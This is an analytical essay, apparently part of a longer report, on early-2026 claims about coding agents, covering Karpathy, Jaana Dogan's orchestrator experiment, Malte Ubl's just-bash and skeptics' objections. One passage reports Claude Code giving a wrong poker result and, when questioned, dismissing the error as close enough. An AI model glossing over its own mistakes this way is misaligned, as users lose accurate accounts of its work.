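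Karpathy attached "a number of asterisks" to the claim, and it does need qualifying. Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, said in June 2025 that he mostly used Claude Code, "almost entirely hands-off", and repeated this in *A Year Of Vibes* (Ronacher, 2025) four days before Karpathy's holiday post. Karpathy himself was using agents daily in October. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* (Dubach) reports that he called the earlier tools "kind of helpful" in a later interview with the investment firm Sequoia. That milder description is probably closer to the truth. Agents became good enough for most of Karpathy's work in December, but other people reached that point earlier or later.

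In March he published autoresearch, a system in which a coding agent runs experiments on nanochat's training code and keeps the changes that help. Fortune's profile of him (2026) reports that 700 experiments produced 20 improvements, which he said cut a larger model's training time by 11%. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, tried a variant on Liquid, the company's 20-year-old template software. Willison reported that Liquid ran 53% faster on its benchmarks after about 120 experiments.

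Karpathy still felt behind. That same month he said on the *No Priors* podcast that he was in a state of "psychosis" over agents and nervous about not being at the forefront. When the host, Sarah Guo, said that the user had become the limiting factor, he agreed and called it "a skill issue" (transcript in *Andrej Karpathy on code agents autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*).

In April he argued that people disagreed about AI partly because they were using different products. Someone trying a free voice assistant sees it fumble silly questions, while someone paying for the best version of Codex can watch it reorganise a whole code base in an hour. He thought AI had improved so fast at coding because tests give clear pass or fail results to train on, and because businesses pay for it. In June, by then at Anthropic, he wrote in response to Claude Fable 5 that working software "increasingly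 comes out on a tap" and that he wanted more and more of it.

### Is it a matter of skill?

Karpathy's account is good evidence about how he himself works. It is better evidence than most holiday posts because he had publicly said nearly the opposite in October and had no agent to sell. Autoresearch adds a result that doesn't depend on how he felt. That result came from nanochat, the project on which agents had disappointed him, though tuning code against a score is easier for an agent than fitting code into an unusual design.

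Karpathy's account is much weaker evidence about other programmers, because nanochat is a small project and he decides what goes into it. Osmani found that agents also wrote 80% or more of his code on new side projects, but that large existing applications were "very different", especially on a team. Agents don't have access to a company's unwritten rules, and colleagues have to understand what the agents changed.

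A worse problem with the skill claim is that no failure can count against it, because a believer can always reply that a better prompt would have worked. The programmer in *Some thoughts on LLM coding* ended up restructuring half a dozen similar functions by hand, which took under an hour and left a tenth of the code. A better prompt might have got the same result from the model, since Karpathy gets 1,000 lines cut to 100 just by asking. But he has to do the hard part himself, which is seeing the simpler design, before he can ask for it.

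Karpathy's own history also counts against the claim. A reader who told him in October that his trouble with nanochat was a skill issue would have been wrong by his later account, which was that the agents basically didn't work yet. He is one of the most experienced people in the field, and he attributes the change in December to the models. A programmer who fails with an agent today, on some other kind of code, could also be right to blame the tool.

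Some shortfalls may come from neither the model nor the user. In *becausecurious's shortform*, a regular Claude Code user points out that even easily built features need review and make the system more complicated. The user soon ran out of ideas worth even the time it takes to write a prompt, and concedes that this might be "somewhat of a skill issue" but thinks some of the effect will always remain.

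The best reply on Karpathy's behalf is that the skill needn't be mysterious, because he has said what it consists of. Like Cherny, he advises letting the agent check its own work. He would also give it a test of success instead of step-by-step instructions, have it write the tests first, and get a simple, correct version before asking for a fast one. The user in *How I became a 5x engineer with Claude Code* reads every changed line afterwards. Because these methods are written down, the claim that skill matters can be tested by comparing people who follow them with people who don't. Skill could also matter in January even if the model was too weak in October for it to help.

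Some evidence suggests that users differ a lot. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January 2026, produced by seven of its technical staff. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to about 13 times across the seven people. They had the same employer and used the same tool in the same month, so the wide spread fits what Karpathy would predict. But they were doing different tasks, and a language model estimated how long each task would have taken by hand. The person at 13 times may be the most skilled user, or may just have had the work best suited to an agent. To find out which, someone would have to give similar programmers the same tasks and teach only half of them Karpathy's methods.

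## Jaana Dogan: a team's work regenerated in an hour

Jaana Dogan's post described a single experiment, whereas Karpathy had described a change in how he worked over several months. She was a principal engineer at Google, a senior technical rank, and worked on the Gemini API, which lets outside programmers use Google's Gemini models. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, she had spent more than 12 years at Google over several stints and had also worked at Amazon Web Services and GitHub. Her post had 5.4 million views within hours.

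### What an agent orchestrator does

The experiment was to build a distributed agent orchestrator, a system that coordinates several AI agents working on the same job from different machines. Using different machines makes coordination much harder because one machine or connection can fail while the others keep working.

An insurer might use agents to handle claims for damaged cars. One agent examines the photos, another checks the policy, and a third sends the payment once a human has approved the amount. The approval may take two days. Keeping an agent running that long is wasteful, so the orchestrator has to save the agent's state, shut it down, and restart it when the answer arrives. If the first two agents update the claim at the same time, one may overwrite the other's changes.

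A crash during the payment is worse. The orchestrator can log each finished step, so a restarted agent continues from the last one. But if the machine fails after the bank accepts the payment and before the log records it, the restarted agent finds no payment in the log and sends another. One fix is to give every payment a unique number, so the bank ignores the repeat. Someone has to anticipate this failure, though, and a demonstration in which nothing crashes won't reveal it.

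*Introducing Agent Executor, Google’s distributed Agent Runtime* (Dogan and Bao, 2026) later listed crash recovery and conflicting updates among the problems such a system has to solve. Dogan and Bao also wanted users who lose their connection to get the messages they missed, and agents to run in isolation so that code they generate can't do damage elsewhere.

### The post of 3 January

Dogan posted on 3 January 2026, European time. She began with "I'm not joking and this isn't funny", and wrote that Google had been trying to build distributed agent orchestrators since the previous year, but not everyone agreed on the various options. She gave Claude Code a description of the problem, and "it generated what we built last year in an hour". She added that the result wasn't perfect and that she was still iterating on it.

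Willison (2026) copied the post to his blog along with a reply in which Dogan described her prompt. The prompt was three paragraphs long and not very detailed, and it left out the specifics of Google's work because she couldn't share anything proprietary. Her aim was to test Claude Code, and what she had it build was only a toy that drew on ideas already around. She replied the same day she posted, so anyone who read the replies could see that she hadn't replaced a Google product.

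### The clarification of 4 January

The next day she wrote a longer thread to "cut through the noise", which The Decoder added to its article. She said Google had built several versions of the system over the past year, with different tradeoffs and no clear winner. A coding agent given the best ideas that survived from that work, she wrote, can produce a decent toy version in about an hour. Hers wasn't production grade, but she called it "a useful starting point".

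She also explained why it went so fast. Engineers need years to learn ideas, try them in products and find patterns that last, but once they have that knowledge, building isn't so hard anymore, and starting fresh frees them from the baggage of older code. She thought it was now "totally trivial" to take what you know and build it again, which hadn't been possible before.

### The headlines

The Decoder ran the headline that Claude Code had "built in one hour what her team spent a year on", and kept it after adding the clarification above the article. Storyboard18 published *One year of Google’s work done in an hour by Claude Code* (2026) on 5 January. *'This Isn't Funny'* (Rahul M, 2026) also had the hour and the year in its headline, and explained further down that the output wasn't ready for production and that Google's teams had already built several versions.

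*claude codes*, a roundup of posts about the tool, includes the same claim directly above Dogan's own words, along with the remark that the really shocking part is Google letting its engineers use Claude Code. Google did not let them use it for internal work.

Dogan's wording and the headlines' wording differ only slightly. She compared the agent's output with what Google had built. The headlines compared an hour of effort with a year of effort. In her sentence, "last year" gives the date of Google's work and not its length. But it's easy to see how people read it the other way, since she had just written that Google had been trying since last year, and her opening line hardly encouraged caution. (PPC Land and Storyboard18 also put the work in 2024. "Last year" in a post from January 2026 means 2025.)

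### Where the year went

The team did spend a year on the project. In another reply, which PPC Land quotes, Dogan wrote that the "last 12 months was about validating different options for us". Her colleagues had to build several designs, compare them, and argue about which to adopt. She conceded that organisational inertia can be real, but said it's also hard to build infrastructure that suits many different uses at a large company. She didn't say how many people worked on the project or how much of their time went into writing code.

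In an hour, Claude Code did the work of writing one more version. It didn't choose among versions, get other teams to accept the choice, or make the system able to survive crashes, heavy use and attacks. An agent may well write a log of finished steps within the hour, but finding out that the log permits a double payment can take much longer, especially if the crash that causes it is rare.

Paul Graham, who co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator, drew a different lesson. He replied that AI "cuts through bureaucracy", because it will produce a first version while a big organisation is paralysed by indecision. But Google already had several first versions, and another one doesn't settle which to use. Graham's point works better in a modified form. If agents can build a version in an hour, a divided team can build every option and test them side by side instead of arguing over diagrams,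 which would shorten the exploring as well as the coding.

### How much faster the whole project gets

The effect of faster coding depends on how much of a project is coding. If a share f of the work is writing code, and that part becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it speeds up.

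A hypothetical project takes 50 weeks, and an agent makes the coding 100 times faster. If coding is 30% of the work, 15 weeks of coding shrink to less than a day but the other 35 weeks remain, so the project finishes about 1.4 times faster. If coding is 80% of the work, 40 weeks shrink to two days and 10 weeks remain, so the project finishes about 4.8 times faster.

| Share of the work that is coding | Coding 10 times faster | Coding 100 times faster | Coding takes no time at all |
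|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

In the first row, a better agent makes almost no difference. Even if coding were instant, the remaining 70% would still limit the project's speed.

A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, so doing a literal year's work in an hour would be a 2,000-fold speed-up. By the formula, this is possible only if everything other than coding took less than one hour of that year, and a single meeting about the rival designs would have used up that hour.

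The formula assumes that the other work takes as long as before, but agents could shorten the exploring, as in the modified version of Graham's argument, or produce so much code that people spend longer reviewing it. The share f is also uncertain for Google's project. Building several versions to compare them is coding too, so f may have been higher than the talk of disagreement suggests.

### Did Claude Code find the design by itself?

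Dogan's statements differ on how much design guidance she gave. In the thread of 4 January, she wrote about agents "prompted with the best ideas that survived", which suggests that she put the year's lessons into the prompt. But she also wrote that she hadn't prompted in depth about design choices and was surprised by how good the recommendations were. In a reply the same day, she wrote that she already had the best design in mind, but that Claude Code arrived at it "without instructions".

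Both accounts could be partly true. After a year on a problem, an engineer knows which requirements matter, so three paragraphs that never mention a design can still contain a lot of what the team learned. It's not clear that she could have written them in January 2025. Her posts included neither the prompt nor the code, so outsiders can't check.

The match is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Dogan didn't say which pattern it was. Logging every step and sending all changes through a single controller are both old database ideas that presumably appear many times in the public code used to train models. If the pattern was one like these, Claude Code may have picked it because it's the usual choice. That would still help an engineer who didn't know the usual choice, but it isn't the same as working through Google's tradeoffs.

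A skeptic could object that Dogan compared a prototype with a product. Good engineers who already know the design have always been able to write a toy version far faster than a team can ship something other people depend on. The fair comparison is with the time she would have needed to write the same toy by hand, which she never gave. If it was two weeks, or 80 working hours, Claude Code made the coding 80 times faster. That would be a remarkable speedup, but it would have saved her about two weeks of work, far less than a year.

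This objection is right about the headlines, but it is much weaker against what Dogan claimed on 4 January, that building from settled knowledge now takes little effort. Gene Sobolev, whose reply PPC Land quotes, had rebuilt one of his systems within hours, and credited the three years he had already spent on it. A new idea had taken him a few months just to understand. He and Dogan agree that the building got easier, and neither claims that an agent could have skipped the years of learning. Her remark that the agent found the right design without instructions is the only real evidence that an agent might do more than the building, and one unpublished prompt isn't enough to settle that.

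### Her advice to skeptics

Dogan advised skeptics to try an agent in a field where they are already experts, and to build something complex from scratch so that they can judge the result.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who spent six years of a PhD making poker bots, did something similar over the same break. *claude codes* reproduces his account. He used OpenAI's Codex to write a program that calculates good play on the river, the last betting round in Texas hold'em, and made another version with Claude Code for comparison. He asked Claude Code for the expected result of always folding when a player already has $100 in the pot. A player who folds loses exactly that $100, but Claude Code gave a loss of $93. When Brown said this was strange, it replied that $93 was close to $100.

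The program failed to account for the fact that a card in one player's hand can't also be in the other's. Codex made different mistakes. Brown still got working programs and said the tools let him iterate much faster, but he doubted that many other people could have succeeded with them, and a beginner might well have accepted the $93.

Mitchell Hashimoto, co-founder of HashiCorp, used a stricter version of Dogan's test when he was learning to use agents. Willison noted in February that Hashimoto did his work by hand first and then had agents recreate the same solution. He could then compare the agents' solution with his own, and he knew how long the manual version had taken, which Dogan did not report.

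Following this advice is a good way for experts to find out what an agent can do for them, but it reveals little about what a newcomer would get from the same tool, because experts write better prompts. The advice also involves building a project from scratch, which is easier for an agent than working on a large existing one.

### Google's rules and its own orchestrator

When someone asked whether Google used Claude Code, Dogan answered that engineers could use it only for open-source projects, not internal work. Another user asked when Gemini would reach this level. "We are working hard right now," she replied. "The models and the harness." She praised Anthropic's harness in particular and said beating it was the goal.

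In April, Bloomberg reported that most Google employees still couldn't use Claude Code or Codex, because of security concerns, though they could request an exception if they had a business case. Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding* carried an excerpt in which people familiar with the company said that some of its engineers preferred Claude Code. *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that by September Google had expanded internal access to a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5. Engineers had quotas and had to use the model inside Antigravity, Google's own development platform, instead of Anthropic's harness.

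On 20 May, Google released Agent Executor, an open-source orchestrator that runs agents across many machines and resumes them after interruptions. Dogan and Bao, who introduced it, said it drew on what Google had learned from solving these problems internally. They didn't mention the January experiment, and it is unknown whether any of its code or design went into Agent Executor.

The project's history fits her clarification. According to pkg.go.dev's *Agent Executor (AX)* (2026), teams across Google had built several such systems over the years, kept solving similar problems, and noticed that certain patterns lasted. The team that maintains Agent Executor also works on Google's internal system.

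Agent Executor was released only as a preview, four and a half months after Dogan's post. The first release, described on pkg.go.dev, had a command for copying an agent's run from an earlier point to try a different path. By the 13 August version, the instructions no longer mentioned that command. The developers were carrying out "a significant architectural redesign", had paused outside contributions, and warned users to expect major breaking changes before a stable release.

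## Malte Ubl: a year's project in a week

Malte Ubl told Olson of the Wall Street Journal that it took him a week to finish a complex project that would have taken about a year without AI. Dogan, by contrast, never said that Claude Code had saved her a year.

Ubl is the chief technology officer of Vercel. According to Orosz, he has been a software engineer for more than 20 years and spent 11 of them at Google. There he led engineering for desktop and tablet search. He also founded JSConf EU, a conference for JavaScript programmers (WeAreDevelopers, *Malte Ubl*).

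### Why Vercel gains

Vercel supplies the always-on computers that send its customers' websites to visitors. Each time a customer submits new code, Vercel builds it and puts it online, which programmers call a deployment. Forbes' *This Argentine Billionaire's Startup Vercel* (2026) lists Under Armour, Stripe and Sonos among its customers, and reports that investors valued the company at $9.3 billion in September 2025. Forbes compared Vercel to the merchants who sold picks and shovels in a gold rush, because someone has to host all the code that agents write.

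Vercel charges by use, so it earns more when customers deploy more software and when that software does more work. Its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, told a meeting of startup founders that coding agents made about 30% of deployments, up from the low single digits a few months earlier. Teams using Claude deployed 7.5 times as often as teams that didn't, according to Notable Capital's *Meet your new customer*, which reported the meeting. This doesn't mean Claude made them 7.5 times faster, because busy teams may be more likely to use it, and an agent that deploys after every small change also raises the count.

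On 9 April 2026 Vercel said that weekly deployments had doubled in three months, in a post preserved in *Tweets about Vercel* (2026), an archive of posts about the company. Agents triggered 30% of the new total, so deployments triggered by people had also risen, by at least 40%. Agents had presumably written some of the code in those deployments too.

Ubl's employer profits if people believe him, which is a reason to look closely at his figure but not to assume he made it up.

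### Seventy hours against a year

Ubl told Olson that he spent ten hours a day of his vacation building new software. If he spent all of that time on the project for seven days, it took 70 hours, which is about 29 times faster than a working year of 2,000 hours. Comparing a calendar year with a week gives a ratio of 52, but part of that difference comes from Ubl's long days, which he could have worked without Claude Code.

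The ratio also depends on what he meant by a year. He had a full-time job as a chief technology officer, so he may well have meant a year of weekends spent on a side project.

| What "a year" might mean | Hours without AI | Ratio to 70 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time work | 2,000 | 29 |
| One day a week | 400 | 6 |
| Four hours every weekend | 200 | 3 |

All three would be large gains, but a company that plans its hiring around the first will be badly disappointed if the third is right.

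The year is Ubl's estimate of how long the project would have taken without Claude Code, since he built it only once, with the tool. The estimate could be too low, because programmers often underestimate how long their own work will take. It could also be too high, because someone facing a year of work would probably have dropped features, borrowed existing code, or not started. Karpathy's point about doing more things rather than the same things faster also applies here.

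In an earlier interview with Rubio-Licht, in *Vibe coding's real win*, Ubl said there was nothing wrong with starting from the much smaller "30% speed boost" that developers got from tools like Copilot and Cursor. But he thought changing the whole software development process had more potential. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the 30% was for a company's developers doing their existing jobs, while the year in a week was for one expert working on his own project with a newer model and no meetings.

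He also told Olson that each run gave him an endorphin rush like playing a Las Vegas slot machine. The comparison isn't very flattering, since slot machines pay out unpredictably and people keep playing partly because the next pull might win. Karpathy made much the same point when he compared the tool to an unfamiliar weapon. Ubl's enjoyment may also have made him a poor judge of how long the project would have taken without Claude Code.

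### just-bash

Olson didn't name the project. In late December, Ubl, who posts on X as cramforce, published what he called his "holiday project", just-bash, which other programmers could download and try. It may or may not be the project he described to the Journal.

Bash is a shell, a program that reads typed commands and carries them out. It has been standard on Linux computers for decades, and coding agents use it constantly to search files and run programs. Agents can also use it for other work. Early in December, Drew Bredvick described a Vercel agent, running on Opus 4.5, that researched customer accounts. It had the notes from sales calls as ordinary files and used shell commands to pick out what it needed. This cut the cost of a call to the agent from about $1.00 to about $0.25. Bredvick thought the answers were better too, though only "based on vibes".

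An agent with a real shell can also delete files or read passwords. The usual protection is a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, but it takes time to start and costs money to run. Ubl instead wrote an imitation of bash in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that adds checks on data types. The agent types the same commands, and the imitation works out the results without running the real programs.

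Suppose an agent wants to know how many lines in a file of call notes mention refunds. It can write:

`grep refund calls.txt | wc -l > count.txt`

The first command, grep, picks out the lines containing "refund". The vertical bar passes them to wc, which counts them, and the arrow saves the number in a new file. In just-bash this takes three parts:

1. The parser reads the line of text and works out its structure, which it records as a syntax tree. The top of this tree is a pipeline, with one branch for grep and another for wc. The second branch also notes that the output goes to count.txt.
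2. The interpreter starts at the top of the tree and works down. It runs grep, keeps the matching lines, and hands them to wc. In ordinary bash, these are separate programs that the operating system starts. Here they are functions written in TypeScript.
3. The file system holds the files. It is essentially a table in the computer's memory that matches file names to contents. The command reads calls.txt from the table and adds count.txt to it, and nothing on the disk changes.

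The owner can also lay this table over a real folder, so that the agent can read the folder's files while anything it writes stays in memory. Ubl said the agent couldn't get out of the folder it was given.

The parser uses recursive descent, a technique that computer science courses teach early. It has one function for each kind of construction in the language, and the functions call each other because a loop, for example, can contain a condition that contains a pipeline. Ubl wrote that coding agents are great at textbook parsers and interpreters like these, and good at reproducing bash.

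### Tests that someone else had written

Bash is hard to imitate because it has many odd rules. For example, if a variable called file contains the name "my notes.txt", the command `cat $file` tries to open two files, "my" and "notes.txt", because bash splits the name at the space. It opens one file if the variable is in quotation marks. An imitation that gets this wrong will work most of the time but fail on file names that contain spaces.

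Ubl imported an existing suite of bash compatibility tests from Oils, an open-source project that is building a new shell, so he didn't have to list these rules himself. Each test consists of a short script and its expected output, so the agent can run the suite after every change without asking anyone whether the result is right. Cherny recommends giving Claude this kind of check.

Few projects seem better suited to a coding agent than just-bash. It was new, with no existing code to fit into, and the training data must contain an enormous number of shell scripts. If the tests missed something, the agent could in principle run the same script in real bash and compare the results. Karpathy's nanochat had almost none of these advantages in October, and neither does a company's billing system, where only someone in accounts may know the unusual rules.

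Ubl reported that just-bash passed "a very good chunk" of the tests, without giving a number. He said Opus 4.5 had written essentially all of the code, there was a lot of it, and he hadn't read it all. He called the result "very much a hack" but said it also seemed really useful.

He also called it fast and secure, but added "caveats apply". The caveat matters more for security than for speed. Anyone can time a command, and ordinary use shows whether ordinary scripts work, but an attacker looks for the one strange script that nobody tried. Compatibility tests don't check for that, and an author who hasn't read all of the code can't rule it out. In March, Matthew Binshtok shared a related warning from Vercel's blog about code written by agents. He thought such code was dangerous because it passes its tests and looks ready for production.

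### What other programmers made of it

In an early reply on X, filipbxf liked the idea but asked whether a TypeScript simulation of some commands was really bash, and what would happen when an agent needed a real program. Ubl had addressed the second question in his announcement, saying that programmers who needed more than the simulation could use the same code with Vercel Sandbox, which runs real virtual machines. The free holiday project therefore also leads people towards a paid product, which became generally available at the end of January.

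People started using just-bash, and by 27 January it could also run Python. Lütke of Shopify called it some of Vercel's finest work. On 4 February Willison put it inside a small server that Python programs could control, which he described in *just-bash* (Willison, 2026). In April the database company Upstash used it to present a database to agents as a folder of files. When an agent typed a grep command, Upstash's software intercepted it and searched the database instead.

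elixir-ai-tools' *JustBash* (2026) reproduces Ubl's copy in another programming language, Elixir. All of its code came from prompting Opus 4.5. This was probably easier than Ubl's project, since the model could work from his version.

The sharpest criticism came in February, in *Just-bash*, a thread that tosh started on Hacker News. A commenter called gaigalas pointed to the project's long list of differences from real bash. Gaigalas argued that the shell suits models because it hardly ever changes and everything in it works reliably, and that small incompatibilities sometimes turn out to be dead ends in the design. Ubl replied that only extreme edge cases were missing, that other versions of bash differ on those too, and that he hadn't seen a command fail in a while.

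Willison defended the project on different grounds. He thought gaps didn't matter much as long as the error messages were clear, because a model can read the message and try another way. This works for an agent that writes a fresh script each time, though it doesn't help people who want to run a script from 2005, whom just-bash isn't meant for. The defence applies only to failures that produce an error. If the imitation of grep quietly skips some matching lines, the model gets a wrong count and no error to prompt another try.

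Another commenter expected commands written in JavaScript to be incredibly slow. Ubl answered that they were very fast, because just-bash doesn't have to start a new program for each command. Willison added that the model spends far longer thinking between commands than the commands take to run.

Commenters made less progress on security. Gaigalas said the sandbox seemed insufficient but didn't name a way to escape it. Another commenter, otterley, thought that isolating programs was the operating system's job and that protections built on top of it were limited. Otterley's objection is the stronger one because it doesn't depend on finding a particular bug. One user, andrewingram, had built prototypes with just-bash and found it worked very well, but couldn't use it in production with his company's setup.

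Gaigalas also warned that reimplementing bash was a "herculean effort", which gives some support to Ubl's general claim. If just-bash was anything like the project Ubl described to Olson, a year by hand isn't an absurd estimate for a complete version, though the version he had after the holidays was incomplete.

In a later post, again as cramforce, Ubl announced that just-bash could now read a script into a syntax tree, change the tree, and turn it back into a script without running anything. He gave the example of an agent that runs a long set of tests, asks to see only the end of the output, and then realises it needed something from the middle. If just-bash has changed the script to save the full output, the agent doesn't have to run the tests again. just-bash can also list every command in a script, so that a harness can ask the user's permission before running the script. Searching the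 text for command names is less reliable, because one command can be nested inside another.

### "What it did wrong"

On 31 January Ubl wrote that his "new primary job" was to tell AI what it did wrong. He was replying to Anthropic's post about an experiment in which software engineers who used AI mastered less of what they were working on. Ubl said his experience was the opposite, and that correcting the model had given him a deeper understanding of bash, file systems, the SQLite database and the Postgres wire protocol (the format programs use to exchange messages with a Postgres database) than he would otherwise have had. O'Laughlin and colleagues listed the remark among examples of famous engineers who were vibe coding, but their summary left out his main point about learning.

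This is possible without reading all the code. A programmer who investigates why a test fails learns the rule that the code broke, even if he never looks at the thousands of lines that passed. But someone who just pastes the error back and waits for the next attempt can end up with the same working program and learn nothing about bash. Ubl also started with more than 20 years of experience, which must have helped him notice when the model was wrong.

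Two of the four things on his list are databases, which suggests that he had been building more than just-bash. The year's work he did in a week could have been something other than just-bash.

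## What doubters and uneasy engineers said

Ubl hadn't read all of the code in just-bash. Burke Holland, a developer advocate at Microsoft, went further and doubted that anyone needed to read such code at all. On 5 January 2026 he published *Opus 4.5 is Going to Change Everything* (2026), about four programs he had built with the model while understanding little of what it wrote:

- a tool for converting images from the Windows right-click menu, with a website to distribute it
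- an app for recording the screen and editing the video
- a mobile app that uploads photos, captions them with AI and schedules them as Facebook posts
- an app that tracks orders by reading emails, and plans driving routes

Part of this was in languages he doesn't know, such as Swift, a language for programming Apple devices. He thought Opus 4.5 was so good at correcting itself that people might no longer have to review the code. "I'm genuinely not sure that they do", he wrote. Security was his biggest concern, and he was only 80% confident in it.

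Programmers argued about the post on Hacker News. Critics raised several separate objections to Holland's projects and to the holiday projects generally, and some have held up much better than others.

### New, small and personal

Holland wrote each of his programs from scratch and decided when it was good enough. Engineers at a bank seldom have either advantage. They mostly change software that other people wrote, and they have to avoid breaking undocumented behavior that customers rely on. On this view, the projects people tried with Claude Code over Christmas left out the hard part of the job.

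Users also choose which work to give the agent. *Claude Code Hits Different*, an enthusiastic newsletter post from Interconnects, describes preferring work that suits Claude and planning to change other work so that Claude can help. Someone who does this will see the agent succeed more often, even if it never improves at the tasks they have stopped giving it.

But some holiday projects were larger and built for work. In *Fragments*, Martin Fowler (2026) quoted a programmer who had used Claude over the break to build Nexus. The system collects Slack discussions, pull request comments and Claude Code session transcripts, and lets colleagues ask questions about them in plain English. It had nearly 13,000 lines of code, a login system and automated tests, and his whole company was due to start using it the following Monday.

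He credited test-driven development, in which the programmer writes a test, checks that it fails, and then writes the code that makes it pass. The test should fail first because a test that passes before the code exists isn't checking anything. He made Claude Code work this way for most of the features.

Nexus was a new project, but one programmer described using Opus 4.5 on an old TypeScript code base of a million lines. In August, the programmer had still done most restructuring by hand because models made so many errors. With Opus 4.5, agents made 80 to 90% of the changes. In one case, the programmer added a setting that marks a database connection as read-only. The model found the dozens of places that opened a connection and correctly worked out whether the code at each one ever wrote to the database.

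More evidence of this kind came later in 2026. Willison (2026) noted in March that Lütke's experiments, besides speeding up Shopify's old Liquid code, cut its memory requests by 61%. In *The Future of Software Engineering with AI*, Orosz (2026) reports a February conversation with Rajeev Rajan, chief technology officer of the software company Atlassian. Rajan said that engineers on some of its teams wrote no code themselves and that teams were producing more, sometimes two to five times as much. Atlassian sells software to programmers, so Rajan isn't a neutral witness, but his teams can't all be working on weekend apps. The objection now holds only as a matter of degree. In April, Robbes and colleagues still found agents in far more of the new projects than the old ones.

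### Web pages and low-level code

Models have been trained on far more public code for websites than for graphics engines or embedded systems, the programs on chips inside things like pumps and cars. Embedded code is also harder for an agent to check. An agent can load a web page in a browser to inspect it, but a fault in a pump controller may appear only on the real pump, and only when two signals arrive almost together.

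In February Orosz met an engineer who writes this kind of code in C and assembly, the language closest to a processor's own instructions. Of everyone Orosz spoke to at his San Francisco conference, only this engineer still wrote more code by hand than with agents. But agents had generated between a third and a half of his low-level code since the launch of Opus 4.5, and the share was rising. This is one engineer's figure, and it measures code rather than time. It is still stronger evidence than an enthusiast's would be, because he was holding out against agents and used them for that much of his code anyway.

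Agents seem to do worse at games. In May, in a Hacker News thread on *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, a user called Insanity, who was trying to vibe code a game with Codex and two of OpenAI's latest models, said the models "really do struggle" and wondered how much of the supposed turning point was marketing. Another user, tptacek, replied to a different question in the thread that people in computer security had seen a big turning point that spring. Both could be right if agents became useful in different fields at different times. It would then have been reasonable for web developers to be amazed in January and for game developers to be baffled by the fuss.

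### Getting stuck

One programmer found the talk about Opus 4.5 "completely alien" to their experience. When they tried to build a note-taking app from scratch, they said, the model could more or less produce features that weren't entirely trivial if given enough hand-holding and bug reports, but left alone it couldn't "code its way out of a wet paper bag". They had noticed basically no change since August.

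Bad setup, which enthusiasts usually blame for such failures, doesn't explain this case well. The programmer had first worked out a detailed specification, an architecture and a step-by-step plan with the model, asked it to write tests before code, and told it to ask plenty of questions. They had also tried giving it a short list of features and letting it take the lead. The model wrote tests, but they didn't catch enough of the bugs. When one model writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding of what the user wants can end up in both.

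The programmer suspected that the enthusiasts were all using the agent for a narrow range of tasks, and that everyone else blamed their own lack of skill and kept quiet. If so, public posts would overstate how well the agents worked, even if every post was honest.

The owner of the million-line code base answered that Opus 4.5 deserved praise but that "can do anything" was overselling it. It still needed close supervision, and the human still did all the architecture. As an example, the programmer described using it to convert about 2,000 lines of tests from an old framework to a new one. The programmer gave the model one converted test as a pattern and made a few corrections after the first 300 lines, and the model then finished the job. Sonnet 4.5 had made more mistakes on the same task and taken three times as long, at about the same cost.

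The agent failed on the new app and did well in the huge old code base, which is the reverse of what the complaint about new projects would predict. A likely explanation is that the old tests specified exactly what the new ones had to do, whereas an English description of a note-taking app leaves many small decisions open. Ubl's just-bash was new, but it had real bash and existing tests to match. Whether the user can say precisely what a correct result is may matter more than whether the project is new.

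The best-known conversion of a doubter in 2026 also fits this explanation. Max Woolf, a self-described skeptic of coding with agents, wrote a very detailed account of trying it, which Willison recommended. He began with simple programs that collected information about YouTube videos and worked up to porting scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning, to another language. That is a far bigger job than building a note-taking app, but the result can be compared with the original library. Woolf's account weakens the claim that agents can't do ambitious work, but it doesn't show that they can build an app to someone's taste from a description, which is what the frustrated programmer wanted.

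### Nobody had maintained the code yet

In *Code Is No Longer the Output*, Patrick White quoted a circulating prediction that within weeks, the people raving about Claude Code would have "a mess of half-working prototypes and no idea how anything works". White agreed that this happens to people who use AI to avoid thinking, but he thought the critics were wrong to assume that code was still a programmer's main output.

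Nobody could have proved the prediction right or wrong in early January, because Opus 4.5 was only six weeks old and software often gets expensive years after someone writes it, when a supplier changes a format or a customer wants something the design doesn't allow.

*Coding Is When We're Least Productive* (2026), a post on the Codemanship blog, makes a more careful version of the argument. It is about "comprehension debt", the build-up of code that nobody on the team understands. The blogger argues that this debt grows as agents write more code, while programmers lose the ability to understand it because they no longer practise. Eventually a serious error will reach customers and nobody will be able to fix it. The blogger asks whom the company would call then, the developer who boasts of not having written code for months or the one who was debugging that kind of code that morning.

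Karpathy thought he could still review code after losing some of his ability to write it, but Holland can't review a language he never learned. His solution was to have the model write code for later models to maintain. He asked for flat, explicit code with few abstractions, divided into modules that a model could discard and rewrite. He used further prompts to look for security holes and parts worth restructuring.

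Rewriting a module is safe only if someone has recorded everything it has to do. Suppose the first version of his order app happened to treat two orders from the same address as one stop. Nobody asked for this and no test covers it, but the driver depends on it. A rewritten module might plan two visits, and an owner who had never read the old code wouldn't know what had changed.

Laura Tacho, former chief technology officer of DX, which measures developers' productivity, presented the closest thing to a test at Orosz's conference in February. Her figures showed that some organisations using AI had twice as many incidents affecting customers, while others had 50% fewer. Her explanation was that AI amplifies what is already there, so well-run companies improve and dysfunctional ones become "dysfunctional faster".

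The explanation is plausible, but it is easy to apply after the fact, because a rise in incidents can itself make a company look badly run. It would be more convincing if she had rated the companies before they adopted AI. Her figures count against the prediction that everyone would end up in a mess, but incidents doubled at some companies, so it is hard to call the worry baseless. It remains strongest for programs like Holland's, where there is no team and nobody has read the code.

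### People with something to sell

Holland works on GitHub Copilot, according to The Changelog's *Opus 4.5 changed everything (Interview)* (2026). Like Dogan and Ball, he stood to gain if more programmers wanted agents of any kind. Most of the famous posts came from people with a stake in AI tools.

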